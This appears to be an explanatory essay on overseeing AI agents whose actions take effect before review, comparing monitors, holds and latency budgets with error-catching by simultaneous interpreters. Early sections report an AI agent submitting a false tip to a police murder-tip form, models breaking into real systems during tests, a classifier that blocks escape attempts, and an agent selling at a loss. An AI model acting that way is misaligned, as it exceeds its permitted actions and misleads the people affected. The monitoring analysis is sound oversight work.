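# Overseeing AI agents whose outputs take effect before anyone can review them

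## Why some outputs cannot wait for review

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or placing orders, with limited human supervision. Overseeing an agent means checking what it does and stopping or correcting it when it goes wrong. This is easy enough when the agent produces a draft, because a person can read the draft before it changes anything outside the agent. But a spoken sentence, a filled order or a turn of a steering wheel takes effect immediately. An overseer has to hold such an output back, intervene while it is under way or deal with its effects afterwards. Simultaneous interpreters, who translate a speech aloud while the speaker is still talking, have worked under this constraint for decades.

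One interpreting error became a diplomatic incident. On 16 October 2007, a Syrian delegate to the disarmament committee of the United Nations General Assembly complained in Arabic about an Israeli air strike on Syria the month before. One interpreter translated the speech into French, and a second translated the French into English. The French was fairly accurate, a UN spokesman said, according to AP, but in the English version the delegate said that Israel had attacked a Syrian nuclear facility. Syria denied having any nuclear facilities. The New York Sun's *Syria Emerges as Victim of Overly Eager Translator* reported that diplomats following the English were shocked.

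The error spread outside the room the same day, when a UN press release repeated it. By noon on 17 October an Israeli newspaper had carried the claim, and a reporter asked whether the delegate had really said it. The General Assembly president's spokesman read the disputed sentence aloud again and explained that officials were still checking it. The exchange is in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2007). AP reported that the check took more than seven hours. The United Nations explained the next day that officials had compared the English with a transcript of the Arabic and found that the word "nuclear" was not in the Arabic. The correction in the United Nations' *Delay in Reaping ‘Disarmament Dividend’ Diverts Resources for Development, Fuels Conflict* also changed the month of the strike from July to September and replaced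 "weapons of mass destruction" with "lethal weapons".

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, running as a software agent, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police web page that collected information about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote on the form, adding that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. It had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating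 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) counts the submission of a sensitive form among behaviours with "minimal real-world impact". That seems to describe the outcome correctly, though Anthropic did not mark the tip as spam.

The two cases differ because some outputs cannot wait for review, while others could wait but nobody has made them. Delegates were listening to the interpreter, who could not have paused for a second opinion without losing the speaker. Nobody was waiting for the police tip, and delaying it by a day would have done almost no harm. It took effect at once only because the agent could submit forms without a check.

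### Three kinds of oversight

Prior approval is a check that an action must pass before the agent carries it out. It requires a way to hold the action, a task that can tolerate the delay, and a checker who can tell from the proposed action what it will do. The checker can be a model instead of a person. At Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) allows or blocks an agent's actions. Only a small share of actions go to the classifier, because many commands are on a list of permitted ones or run in a sandbox, a walled-off environment where they can do little damage. Cursor's engineers also ran the same cases repeatedly, and they usually took a mixed result, such as six allowed and four blocked, as a sign that the classifier's instructions were underspecified.

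Underspecified instructions also contributed to the problem in Philadelphia. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, enter personal data or send anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, ABC News reported. An approver checking the tip against that list might well have allowed it to be sent.

Concurrent monitoring is checking an agent while it acts, with the power to interrupt it. It requires a live view of what the agent is doing, a stop control that works, and enough time to use it. Either a person or software can do the monitoring. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that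 checks for attempts by a model to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs and ends the task, and only then alerts a human. This is prior approval at the level of the single action but concurrent monitoring at the level of the whole task, so it helps to ask which unit a safeguard checks.

Post-hoc review is checking an action after it has taken effect. The reviewer is under less time pressure, but needs a complete record and a reason to look at the right part of it, and the review is most useful while damage can still be repaired. The UN could settle its dispute because it had the Arabic. A complete record is harder to get at the scale of AI agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems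 during tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further case as severe. So the method can work, but the January incident went unnoticed for some seven months, and even a careful reading of the first search's results could not have revealed it.

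Public regulators are even further removed from what agents do. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a study of the European Union's AI Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the intermittent oversight regulators now rely on does not equip them to follow AI agents or intervene in their actions. The Act imposes oversight duties on providers, but its drafters had in mind systems whose risks stay fairly stable once in use. Its obligations for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

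### The timeline of an error

How fast does a check have to be? Suppose an agent produces a harmful output at time zero and the output takes effect at once. A monitor needs *d* seconds to detect the error. A person or a program needs another *c* seconds to decide what to do. Stopping the action takes *s* seconds more, since the command has to reach the agent and do its work. The point of no return, after which nobody can prevent the effect or fully reverse it, comes *T* seconds after the output. Oversight prevents the harm only if

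*d* + *c* + *s* < *T*.

The right-hand side is the latency budget: the time available for detecting, deciding and stopping. One way to enlarge it is to hold the output for *h* seconds before releasing it. The effect then begins *h* seconds later, the point of no return moves with it, and the condition relaxes to

*d* + *c* + *s* < *T* + *h*.

This assumes that the monitor can see the output during the hold. If it cannot, detection starts *h* seconds later and the hold gains nothing. Prior approval is the special case in which *h* has no fixed length and the output is held until the check is over. If an effect is irreversible as soon as it occurs, *T* is zero, and only a hold can prevent the harm.

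An agent might email a customer the wrong price. The company's mail server queues outgoing messages for 4 seconds, after which nobody can recall them, so *T* = 4. The monitor takes 2 seconds to notice the mistake, the decision takes 3 and the recall takes 1. The total is 6 seconds, which is 2 seconds too late. Adding a 3-second hold increases the time available to 7 seconds, so the recall succeeds with 1 second left.

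An agent that acts *r* times a second completes *r*(*d* + *c* + *s*) further actions before it stops, so if it repeats the mistake 10 times a second, it writes 10 × 6 = 60 more emails. By the time it stops, the server has sent out the first email and about 20 of the later ones. The other 40 are still in the queue, where someone can delete them. With the 3-second hold, all of the emails would still be there. But if a person needs five minutes to make the decision, the total delay is 303 seconds and the agent writes 3,030 further emails. The queue and the hold together then keep only the last 70 or so from going out. For a fast agent, waiting for a careful human decision can therefore allow more damage than any other part of the check. It may be better to have a program pause the agent first and let the person decide afterwards.

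Slow agents can also pile up errors if *d* is long enough. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude ran a small office vending machine for a month. It repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and the machine had lost money by the end. No single sale would have justified an alarm, so a monitor that checks actions one by one may take a long time to detect such a loss.

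An error has a separate deadline for each harm that might follow, although the inequality appears to give it only one. For the delegates who heard the English in 2007, *T* was practically zero. For readers of the press release, it was the few hours until the release came out, and a quick comparison with the Arabic in that time would have kept the error out of print. The actual check came a day later, after the newspapers had printed the error. In Philadelphia, the false tip entered the police records immediately, but it could also have wasted a detective's time, a separate harm with a later deadline. The tip went to spam on the police side before that happened. Officials did not explain why, so it is hard to say whether the next one would go there too.

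### Reversible, compensable and permanent effects

The argument so far depends on *T*, which in turn depends on what kind of effect the action has. A reversible effect is one that somebody can undo exactly, as when a programmer restores the previous version of a file. Its point of no return may be days or months away, in which case reviewing the action afterward can be good enough. Other effects allow only compensation, which is a second action that offsets the first without restoring the earlier state. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but not the time spent asking for it. A permanent effect, such as a listener learning a secret, can be neither undone nor offset.

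The UN could only partly repair the harm from its interpreter's error. It issued a corrected press release and expressed regret. Dawn's *Syria gets UN apology* (2007) reported that by 22 October the UN had also reprimanded the interpreter and apologised to the Syrian mission, which accepted that the error was unintended. This repaired relations with Syria but did less for people who had read the headlines. At the briefing on 18 October, a reporter asked what the UN would say to those who suspected that the delegate really had said "nuclear" and that the correction was a cover-up. The spokesperson invited reporters to take the recording to their own Arabic interpreter. Errors on live television are harder to repair. An interpreter for the news channel Al Arabiya once mistranslated King Charles III as saying he was pleased to announce his mother's death, and according to MultiLingual's *Al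 Arabiya interpreter goes viral for questionable error*, the footage then spread on Arabic-language social media.

The same action can be reversible in some circumstances and not in others. Deleting a company's database is reversible if there is a recent backup and may be permanent if there is none. Reversibility can also change over time. A wrong figure in a shared spreadsheet is reversible until somebody makes a payment based on it.

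Most of what AI agents do at present seems to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and the company's agents. According to Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, an article on the study, 80% of actions came from agents with some form of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Nearly half of all tool use was in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to reverse. But 0.8% of a million actions is 8,000, and a human who was "in some way" in the loop may not have been able to act in time. The example given of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which the sender can usually follow with a correction, so the 0.8% probably mixes effects that can be compensated for with permanent ones. The distinction matters in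 deciding which actions to hold, since a hold slows harmless actions as well as harmful ones.

### Simultaneous interpreting as a comparison

In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter listens to a speech through headphones and speaks it in another language while the speech goes on. Photographs in UN News' *Juggling a cacophony of tongues, UN interpreters avert linguistic disaster* (2013) show UN interpreters working in glass-walled booths above the meeting. Consecutive interpreters have more time because the speaker pauses to let them talk, and translators of written text can revise their work before anyone reads it. A simultaneous interpreter has no such interval, and nobody can approve each sentence before the audience hears it. The interpreter must therefore monitor the output while producing it, and decide in the middle of the next sentence whether a slip is worth correcting. A colleague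 in the booth may catch what the interpreter misses. The audience is less able to, since most people listen to an interpreter because they do not understand the original.

This makes interpreting a useful model of oversight under time pressure. It is also practical to study, because anyone who knows both languages can use a recording of them to establish afterwards what the interpreter got wrong and when. Some of the safeguarding happens in advance. In the University of Illinois' *Beyond linguistic fluency* (2026), an interpreter who spent two days on air at a NATO summit describes how the pair in the booth prepared by building military glossaries, following political developments and studying the cadences of speeches. The comparison is limited because an interpreter produces one stream of speech at the pace of a human voice, which keeps *r* low, whereas a software agent may act many times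 a second and in many copies at once. Interpreters do have a short delay of their own, because they speak slightly behind the speaker. This delay, called the ear-voice span, is the closest thing in the booth to a hold.

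## How far interpreters lag behind the speaker, and what the lag buys

When a mail server holds a message for 4 seconds, a monitor can spend all 4 seconds reading it because the server already has the whole text. An interpreter who starts 4 seconds behind the speaker spends most of that time hearing enough to understand the phrase and composing a version in the other language, so only the remaining time can be used for checking. In the latency budget, the hold *h* is therefore the ear-voice span minus the time for listening and composing.

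Suppose an interpreter lags 3 seconds behind the speaker, and needs 1.5 seconds to hear enough and 1.2 seconds to compose the phrase. That leaves 0.3 seconds. The audience hears the words as soon as the interpreter says them, so *T* is zero, and the interpreter must detect that the planned words are wrong, decide to stop them and do so within that time. In practice, interpreters compose the start of a phrase while they are still hearing the end of it, so the subtraction is only a rough guide. Interpreting researchers have disagreed for decades about whether waiting longer helps.

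### Measuring the ear-voice span

To measure an ear-voice span, a researcher picks a word in the speech, finds its equivalent in the interpretation and subtracts the time of the first from the time of the second. If the speaker starts to say "budget" 12.0 seconds into a recording and the interpreter starts to say the German "Haushalt" at 14.8 seconds, the span is 2.8 seconds. Some researchers time every fifth word, some time one word every five seconds, and others time the start of each sentence. The choice seems to matter little, since *Predictors of Ear-Voice Span* (Collard and Defrancq, 2019) reports that a comparison of three methods produced similar averages.

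Their own data come from 180 European Parliament speeches and their interpretations, in six combinations of English, French and Dutch. They timed about one in every ten words the interpreters spoke, which gave 10,864 measurements. The mean lag was 3.03 seconds and the median 2.69. Half of the lags fell between 2 and 4 seconds, 29% were shorter and 21% were longer. The longest was almost 17 seconds. In 11 cases the interpreter guessed what was coming and said the word before the speaker did.

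Lee (2002), in *Ear Voice Span in English into Korean Simultaneous Interpretation*, also found a mean lag of 3 seconds. Lee used 30 recordings of eight professionals interpreting English speeches into Korean, mainly for live television. The sample was 407 English sentences and their Korean versions. The average English sentence lasted 4.5 seconds, so the speaker was about two thirds of the way through it when the interpreter began.

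Researchers cannot measure the lag for words that an interpreter never rendered, so Lee left out the 148 sentences, of 555 in the recorded speeches, that the interpreters had skipped. If interpreters skip sentences mainly when they have fallen too far behind, the published averages are too low, and comparisons of accuracy at different lags miss some of the worst failures. Faster measurement will make larger samples possible but will not solve this problem. *From manual to machine* (2024), by Guo and Han, tested software that measures the lag automatically, using 20 hours of English speech interpreted into Portuguese. The best combination of models had a median error of less than 0.1 seconds.

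Lags add up in relay interpreting, where one interpreter works from another's version, as happened with the Syrian speech in 2007. Two lags of 3 seconds put the final audience 6 seconds behind the speaker, and the second interpreter uses the extra time to listen to a version that may already be wrong. *An empirical study of temporal variables and their correlations* (2020) examined a relay between spoken-language and sign-language interpreters, and measured how far the rendering of a sentence lagged at its start and at its end. The lag at the end had more effect on how closely the signed version kept up. An interpreter can start promptly and still finish late, so the ear-voice span alone may understate how far behind the audience is.

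### What makes the lag longer or shorter

The lag depends partly on word order. In Dutch, part of the verb often comes at the end of the clause, but an interpreter working into English needs it near the beginning. Collard and Defrancq found a median lag into English of 3.13 seconds from Dutch and 2.48 seconds from French. After they allowed for other factors, the lag was about half a second shorter for French speeches.

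The speaker's pace also affects the lag, although findings differ on the direction. In the European Parliament, interpreters lagged slightly further behind faster speakers, by about 0.3 seconds when the speaker fitted ten more words into ten seconds. Lee found the reverse, with English speakers averaging 280 syllables a minute in sentences with long lags and 303 in those with short ones. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the two findings may not conflict. Lee suggests, plausibly, that interpreters facing a fast speaker start early so that material does not pile up.

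In their review of earlier work, Collard and Defrancq report that interpreters lag less when they are experienced or have prepared for the speech. Interpreters who have the text in front of them lag more, perhaps because they have less of it to remember. If so, the usual lag of 3 seconds is due more to the limits of memory than to any judgement about how long a good rendering takes.

An interpreter's lag may depend more on individual habits than on the languages involved. Earlier researchers had reported lags of 10 to 16 seconds for International Sign, a flexible form of signing for audiences with no sign language in common. In a study published by the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters (WASLI, 2020), Nana Gassa Gonga and colleagues filmed two interpreters working into International Sign and two working into the sign language of the Netherlands, all from the same English lectures.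 The lags did not differ significantly between the languages and resembled those of spoken-language interpreters. Differences between the individual interpreters seemed to matter more, though with only four of them, it is hard to separate the effect of the person from that of the language.

### A sentence that turns on its last word

A German speaker says "Die Kommission hat den Vorschlag der Regierung gestern Abend abgelehnt", which is, word for word, "The commission has the proposal of the government yesterday evening rejected". At 150 words a minute, the ten-word sentence takes 4 seconds to say. Until the last word, it could just as well end in "angenommen" ("accepted").

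An interpreter with a lag of 1 second starts speaking at 1.0 seconds and has said "The commission" by 1.8 seconds. English now needs a verb, but the speaker will not finish saying it until 4.0 seconds. The interpreter can wait silently for 2.2 seconds, which gives up the short lag, or guess. If the interpreter guesses "accepted" and the speaker's verb is "rejected", the audience has already heard a false report by the time the interpreter finds out. The interpreter can then only correct the mistake aloud or let it stand. A more cautious interpreter might choose a verb that is true either way, as in "The commission considered the government's proposal last night and rejected it." This works if the interpreter sees the danger in time.

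With a lag of 4 seconds, the interpreter has heard the whole sentence and says "The commission rejected the government's proposal last night." Those eight English words take 3.2 seconds at the same pace. Meanwhile, the speaker says eight words of the next sentence, which might include the number of votes on each side. The interpreter has to take in and remember those numbers while still saying the previous sentence. At any moment, an interpreter 4 seconds behind is holding about ten words in memory, compared with two or three for an interpreter 1 second behind. The longer lag removes the need to guess the verb but makes the interpreter more likely to get the numbers wrong or omit them.

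### Accuracy at short and long lags

The best-known evidence against short lags comes from sign language. *The Effects of Lag Time on Interpreter Errors* (Cokely, 1986) challenged a popular belief that interpreters should keep exactly in time with the speaker. Cokely filmed four professionals interpreting from English into American Sign Language at a US conference, and counted the places where the information in the signing did not match the speech. Two of them lagged by an average of 2 seconds and two by an average of 4, according to WASLI's account of the study. Errors were fewer at longer lags. Cokely argued that interpreters who wait understand more because they have more information. But with only four interpreters, the two who waited longer may have been better at the job.

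Lee's results suggest the opposite. Lee scored each Korean sentence by how well its words corresponded to the English. Sentences with a lag under 2 seconds scored 82.6% on average, while those with a lag over 4 seconds scored 66.8%. A long lag also seemed to hurt the next sentence, which scored 38.6%, compared with 60.0% after a short lag. Interpreters who fell behind tended to stay behind in the next sentence, where the lag averaged 3.83 seconds after a long lag and 2.85 seconds after a short one.

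It is less clear that the long lags caused the errors. The English sentences with long lags were also longer, averaging 24.1 syllables against 16.5, and long sentences are harder to interpret whatever the lag. Lee did not adjust for this difference. The long lags may also be partly a result of difficulty, since an interpreter who is struggling with a sentence starts late and then gets it wrong. Even the better score for the following sentences is below both scores for the current sentence, which would be surprising if Lee scored the same kind of sentence in the same way both times.

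Three later studies of transliterators also found that longer lags went with lower accuracy. Transliterators make English itself visible to deaf people, whereas Cokely's interpreters translated it into a language with its own grammar. *Cued Speech Transliteration* (2016) covered hand cues that show the sounds of speech, *Signing Exact English Transliteration* (Krause and Murray, 2019) covered a signed code for English, and *Conceptually accurate signed English transliteration* (2025) covered a related form of signing. Each study tested 12 transliterators at slow, normal and fast speaking rates. Lag explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy for Cued Speech, 8% for Signing Exact English and 3% for the conceptually accurate form. The speaker's pace had a much larger effect, mainly because transliterators left more out when the speech was fast. Average accuracy in the three studies was only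 54%, 42% and 61% respectively.

These results differ from Cokely's because waiting helps more with one task than the other. Someone cueing English sounds can produce each one almost as soon as it arrives and gains little from knowing how the sentence will end, but waiting still means having more to remember. An interpreter who must rebuild the sentence in another grammar gains more from waiting. Cokely thought that similar languages might allow a shorter lag and very different ones would require a longer one.

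That cannot be the full explanation, because English and Korean differ greatly in word order and Lee still found worse results at long lags. In all these studies the interpreters chose their own lags, so a long lag could reflect skill in one sample and difficulty in another. Assigning lags at random would help to separate the two. For now, very short and very long lags both seem likely to reduce accuracy, but the evidence against very short lags is weaker than teachers of interpreting might suppose. These studies do not establish 3 seconds as the best lag, even though interpreters tend to settle near it.

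Another study, also titled *Conceptually Accurate Signed English transliteration* (2025), tested how well eight skilled receivers understood signed messages that varied in lag and accuracy. They were most likely to understand at least 70% of an utterance when its lag was between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. But lag made no separate contribution once the researchers accounted for accuracy and for mouthing, the silent forming of words on the lips. Receivers probably understood more at short lags because the signing was better.

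### The Effort Models

Daniel Gile, an interpreter and researcher, developed his Effort Models in the early 1980s to explain why good interpreters make mistakes in easy passages. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, divides the work into three Efforts. Listening covers hearing and analysing the speech, memory covers keeping each piece of it until it is needed, and production covers composing and speaking the translation. A fourth demand, coordination, is the work of dividing attention among them. The total demand at any moment is

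total = listening + memory + production + coordination.

Gile claims that each Effort needs attention and that adding one to the others usually increases the total attention required. He warns that this total is not a strict arithmetical sum, because the Efforts may share some resources. Errors occur when the total exceeds the attention available. They can also occur when the interpreter has enough attention overall but gives too little of it to one Effort at the wrong moment.

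The most important claim, Gile's tightrope hypothesis, is that interpreters work close to full capacity most of the time. Suppose an interpreter has 100 units of attention and is using 35 for listening, 25 for memory, 30 for production and 5 for coordination. The speaker then mentions the Pacific Islands Development Commission, one of Gile's own examples of a difficult name, and listening now takes 45 units, which brings the total to 105. The interpreter may mangle the name, or may get it right by taking attention from the other tasks and then lose an easy phrase a few seconds later. Someone looking for the cause of the lost phrase would find nothing difficult in the phrase itself.

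Waiting longer may make listening and production easier because the meaning is clearer, but the interpreter has to hold more in memory. An interpreter who follows closely has less to remember but finds it harder to compose a sentence without knowing how the speaker's will end. On this account, no lag is safe in general, and an interpreter has to keep adjusting it.

### Gile's 1999 experiment

Gile reasoned that if interpreters had plenty of attention to spare, they would make errors mainly in difficult passages, and most of them would make errors in the same passages. If they were near the limit of their attention, they would also make errors in easy passages, and those passages would differ from one interpreter to another.

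Gile used an answer that George Fisher gave to a journalist at the press conference where Kodak introduced him as its new chief executive. The answer was 245 words long and lasted 1 minute 40 seconds. Its content was general, with one technical term, "silver halide", which Gile translated for the participants beforehand. Ten professionals interpreted the answer from English into French. Nine had at least 15 years of regular experience and the tenth had seven. Gile recruited them at work, in the first half of the day and after a turn or two in the booth, so fatigue was probably not the main cause of their errors. As soon as they had finished, he asked them to interpret the same answer again.

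In the first round, at least one of the ten interpreters made an error or omission in 17 segments of the speech. Only one or two went wrong in 8 of these, and all ten never went wrong on the same segment. Three interpreters turned "the imaging side of Kodak" into a remark about Kodak's image, and one of the three also turned a phrase about capturing pictures into one about a captive market. Even the best performers made four errors each, some of them in segments that had no obvious difficulty and that almost everybody else got right.

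The second round is the stronger evidence. Most of the interpreters improved or stayed level, as expected on a second hearing. But 6 of the 9 whose second version Gile could analyse made new errors in segments they had rendered correctly minutes before. Of the 33 errors in the second versions, 11 were new. One interpreter translated "perhaps" correctly the first time but said "certainly" the second time. Three dropped the phrase "let's concentrate on that". They had already shown that they understood the English and could put it into French, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the new errors.

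The sample was small, and Gile identified the errors himself. He counted only flagrant ones and asked at least two other interpreters to confirm them, and none disagreed. This makes it less likely that he counted acceptable renderings as errors, but he could still have missed some errors. The equipment also failed to record one interpreter's second version and lost part of another's. Some of the omissions may have been deliberate, since an interpreter who already knows the speech might well leave out a phrase like "let's concentrate on that", which adds little.

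A larger gap in the argument is that people make careless mistakes even in easy tasks, and these random lapses would produce the same scattered errors as a shortage of attention. Gile showed that many errors do not come from difficult words, but he did not measure how much attention the interpreters had left. To show that they were overloaded, researchers would have to increase the load while keeping the material the same and see whether errors increased.

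### Errors from overload

Changing the speed of a recording comes close to such a test. In an experiment that David Gerver published in 1969, six professionals interpreted French speeches into English at different speeds. They translated more than 90% of the words correctly at speeds up to about 110 words a minute, but less than 60% at 164. Six others, who only repeated the French aloud, were still fluent at 142. *A lexical bottleneck in shadowing and translating of narratives* (van Paridon, Roelofs and Meyer, 2019) reports these figures and describes a stricter version of the experiment, in which 20 Dutch speakers with very good English but no interpreter training worked from children's stories. When the speed rose from 100 to 200 words a minute, the share of words they interpreted correctly fell from 87% to 59%. Their accuracy in repeating the English aloud fell more slowly. Since the stories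 were easy at every speed, the extra errors must have come from the pace, and listening while speaking was harder when they also had to translate.

This supports the idea of overload but suggests the tightrope hypothesis has a limit. Fisher's answer ran at 147 words a minute, well above the pace at which Gerver's professionals began to struggle. Gile's interpreters may have been near their limit because the speech was fast, and might have had attention to spare with a slower speaker. The two experiments used different speeches and opposite directions between French and English, so the comparison is only approximate.

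The two research groups also disagree about what limits interpreters. Van Paridon and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could test Gile's Effort Models. Gile accepted in 1999 that the indirect methods used until then did not amount to systematic testing. Van Paridon and colleagues propose a more specific computer model, in which a person cannot select a word to say and identify an incoming word at the same instant, and so has to alternate between the two. The model reproduced their participants' error rates. Some participants described switching back and forth at high speeds and losing several words at a time when one task took too long. On this view, a speaker's pauses would help by giving the interpreter time to process the words still waiting.

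The Effort Models predict that a difficulty in one place causes trouble further on. Chmiel, Janikowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Lexical frequency modulates current cognitive load, but triggers no spillover effect* by looking for disruptions in fluency around rare words in a collection of Polish and English interpreting. Rare words affected the interpreters' fluency at the time, but not after the interpreters had translated them. That counts against delayed failures from rare words, although a single rare word is a small burden compared with falling 4 seconds behind, and an interpreter can leave something out without audibly hesitating.

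Interpreters need attention to check their own speech. Collard and Defrancq place this self-monitoring within Gile's production Effort, where it competes with listening and memory. An overloaded interpreter is therefore both more likely to make an error and less able to notice it.

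## Which of their own errors interpreters notice and repair

An interpreter who says "accepted" when the speaker said "rejected" may notice at once, a sentence later or not at all. Most of what researchers know about how people catch their own errors comes from studying ordinary speech, in which speakers choose their own message and do not have to listen to anyone else while talking. This research explains fairly well why interpreters catch slips of the tongue and why they can pass on a misunderstanding without hesitating.

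### The perceptual loop

Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, asked 53 Dutch speakers to describe patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. In 2,809 descriptions, they corrected themselves 959 times. One said, in English translation, "Go from left again to, uh, from pink again to blue". After the wrong word, "left", the speaker carried on for three more syllables, stopped, said "uh" and started the phrase again.

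Levelt's explanation, the perceptual loop, is that people check their own speech with the same system they use to understand others. A speaker first decides on a message and then finds the words and sounds for it. This produces inner speech, a plan of the utterance that forms shortly before it is spoken. In the inner loop, the speaker works out what the plan means and compares that with the intended message. The outer loop is the same check applied to the words once they are audible. Either loop can also catch a grammatical mistake or a mispronunciation. On this account, speakers can inspect the words they choose but cannot observe how they choose them.

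Speakers who notice an error stop within about 200 milliseconds, even in the middle of a phrase, which Levelt calls the main interruption rule. One speaker got as far as "to the ye-" before changing it to "to the orange node". The main exception is that speakers tend to finish words that are correct. They cut off the word they were repairing in 23% of repairs that corrected errors, but in only 7% of repairs that made the wording more suitable. Levelt suggests that breaking off a word signals to the listener that it is wrong.

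Many errors escaped both loops. Levelt knew what each pattern looked like, so he could check every colour name in the recordings. The speakers named a wrong colour 472 times and corrected themselves 218 times, so their miss rate (the share of errors a monitor lets through) was 54%. They corrected as few as 15% of the wrong colours in the middle of a phrase but 57% of those at the end. Levelt's explanation is that planning a phrase takes up attention early on and leaves more for checking towards the end. Interpreters may benefit less from this, because at that point they also have to listen to what the person they are interpreting says next.

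### How quickly speakers stop and start again

*Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* (Blackmer and Mitton, 1991) reported the first timings of self-repair in everyday conversation, using 1,525 repairs by 61 speakers. Researchers usually measure two intervals, one from the start of the error to the moment the speaker breaks off, and the other from there to the start of the correction.

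Errors are easier to time when an experimenter provokes them. *Self-monitoring of speech errors* (Quené and Nooteboom, 2023) combined four experiments in which 433 Dutch speakers silently read pairs of words such as "bon zet" and "bek zeef". A prompt then gave them 0.9 seconds to say a pair with the first consonants in the opposite order, such as "zaal boom", and some said "baal zoom" instead. The 32,368 responses included 1,803 errors of the intended kind, and the speakers repaired 27% of these errors. The times at which they broke off clustered around 133 and 592 milliseconds after the start of the wrong consonant.

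The two clusters fit the two loops. *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors* (Nooteboom and Quené, 2019) lists the durations that an earlier computer model of the perceptual loop assumed: 50 milliseconds to hear a word, 100 to recognise it, 50 to compare it with the intended word and 150 to stop speaking. In the latency budget, *d* is therefore 200 milliseconds and *s* is 150. There is no separate decision time *c*, because under the main interruption rule speakers stop as soon as they detect the error. The total is 350 milliseconds, so a speaker who stops after 133 must have found the error in the plan.

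At 150 words a minute, a word lasts 400 milliseconds on average. A speaker who stops after 133 milliseconds has said about a third of the wrong word, usually too little to convey anything to the listener. After 592 milliseconds, the speaker has finished the wrong word and is about halfway through the next one. The inner loop can therefore prevent an interpreter's error from affecting the audience, but the outer loop can only lead to a repair.

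It is less clear how often the inner loop stops a word before any of it is audible. In the computer model, the mouth starts to move while the check is still running, and speech stops about 200 milliseconds after it began. Nooteboom and Quené conclude that complete interceptions are rare. Some do seem to happen, though. *Self-Monitoring in Speaking* (2020) describes an experiment in which speakers swapped consonants less often when the swap would have produced an obscenity. Levelt's recordings also contain 236 hesitations and repetitions after which the speaker changed nothing. Some of these may have been successful interceptions, but Levelt could not tell whether anything had been wrong, or what it was.

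The second interval is often zero. When the Dutch speakers in Nooteboom and Quené's tongue-twister experiments broke off, they often had the correct word ready and said it without a pause. This suggests that speakers don't always follow the main interruption rule, and sometimes keep talking after they notice an error until they have a replacement. Nooteboom and Quené (2020), in *Repairing speech errors*, propose that the replacement comes from competition between word forms, in which the correct word was a candidate all along. If so, an interpreter who says "million" while meaning "billion" should be able to correct it quickly. An interpreter who misheard the number has no correct word ready and has to recover it from memory while the speech goes on.

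### Conflict between competing words

The main rival theory, conflict monitoring, does not require speakers to listen to themselves. It treats the choice of a word as a competition between words (reviewed in Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020, *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*). Suppose a speaker wants to say "white". Normally, "white" might have an activation of 0.9 on an invented scale and "red" 0.1. If the speaker is about to say "red" by mistake, the two might be at 0.6 and 0.5. The speaker can detect trouble from the closeness of these values, without working out what either word means.

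In simulations, a monitor of this kind detected about half of the errors and flagged fewer than 1% of correct words. The share of harmless outputs a monitor flags is its false-alarm rate. When errors are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than detected errors. In 200 words containing one error, a monitor that catches half of all errors and flags 1% of correct words would raise about two false alarms, or four for every error it caught. A speaker who stopped for each false alarm would sound very hesitant.

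Evidence from people with brain damage favours conflict monitoring. Some patients understand speech well and notice other people's errors but miss their own. One woman had lost almost all ability to understand speech, yet she corrected many of her own errors of sound while ignoring her errors of meaning. If a single comprehension system did all the checking, the ability to understand speech and the ability to notice one's own errors should fail together. Gauvin and Hartsuiker conclude that the evidence counts clearly against the perceptual loop. However, conflict monitoring does not explain how a speaker gets from detecting an error to correcting it, so they propose a new model to explain this.

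Quené and Nooteboom studied consonant swaps and reached the opposite conclusion. Speakers rarely confused consonants that sounded very different, but when they did, they were more likely to notice than when the consonants were similar. Conflict monitoring would predict fewer repairs of these errors, because very different sounds should compete less. The argument assumes that such sounds compete less even when a speaker confuses them.

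The speaker's voice in an interpreter's headphones may also partly cover the interpreter's own. In an experiment that Gauvin and Hartsuiker describe, loud noise prevented people from hearing themselves. They still detected 84% of errors in where they formed a consonant in the mouth, compared with 92% without noise, but their detection of voicing errors, such as "b" for "p", fell from 72% to 19%. In a later experiment, noise made no difference even to the errors that speakers caught late, so perhaps people can feel some errors in the movements of their mouths. Another person's speech also interferes differently from noise, because an interpreter has to understand it.

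The dispute is unresolved, but on either account an interpreter can fail to notice an error caused by mishearing. The perceptual loop compares the interpreter's words with the message the interpreter intended, and conflict monitoring detects competition among the words the interpreter might say. An interpreter who hears "fifty" as "fifteen" intends to say "fifteen", so the word matches the intention and may have no competitor.

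### Slips in interpreted speech

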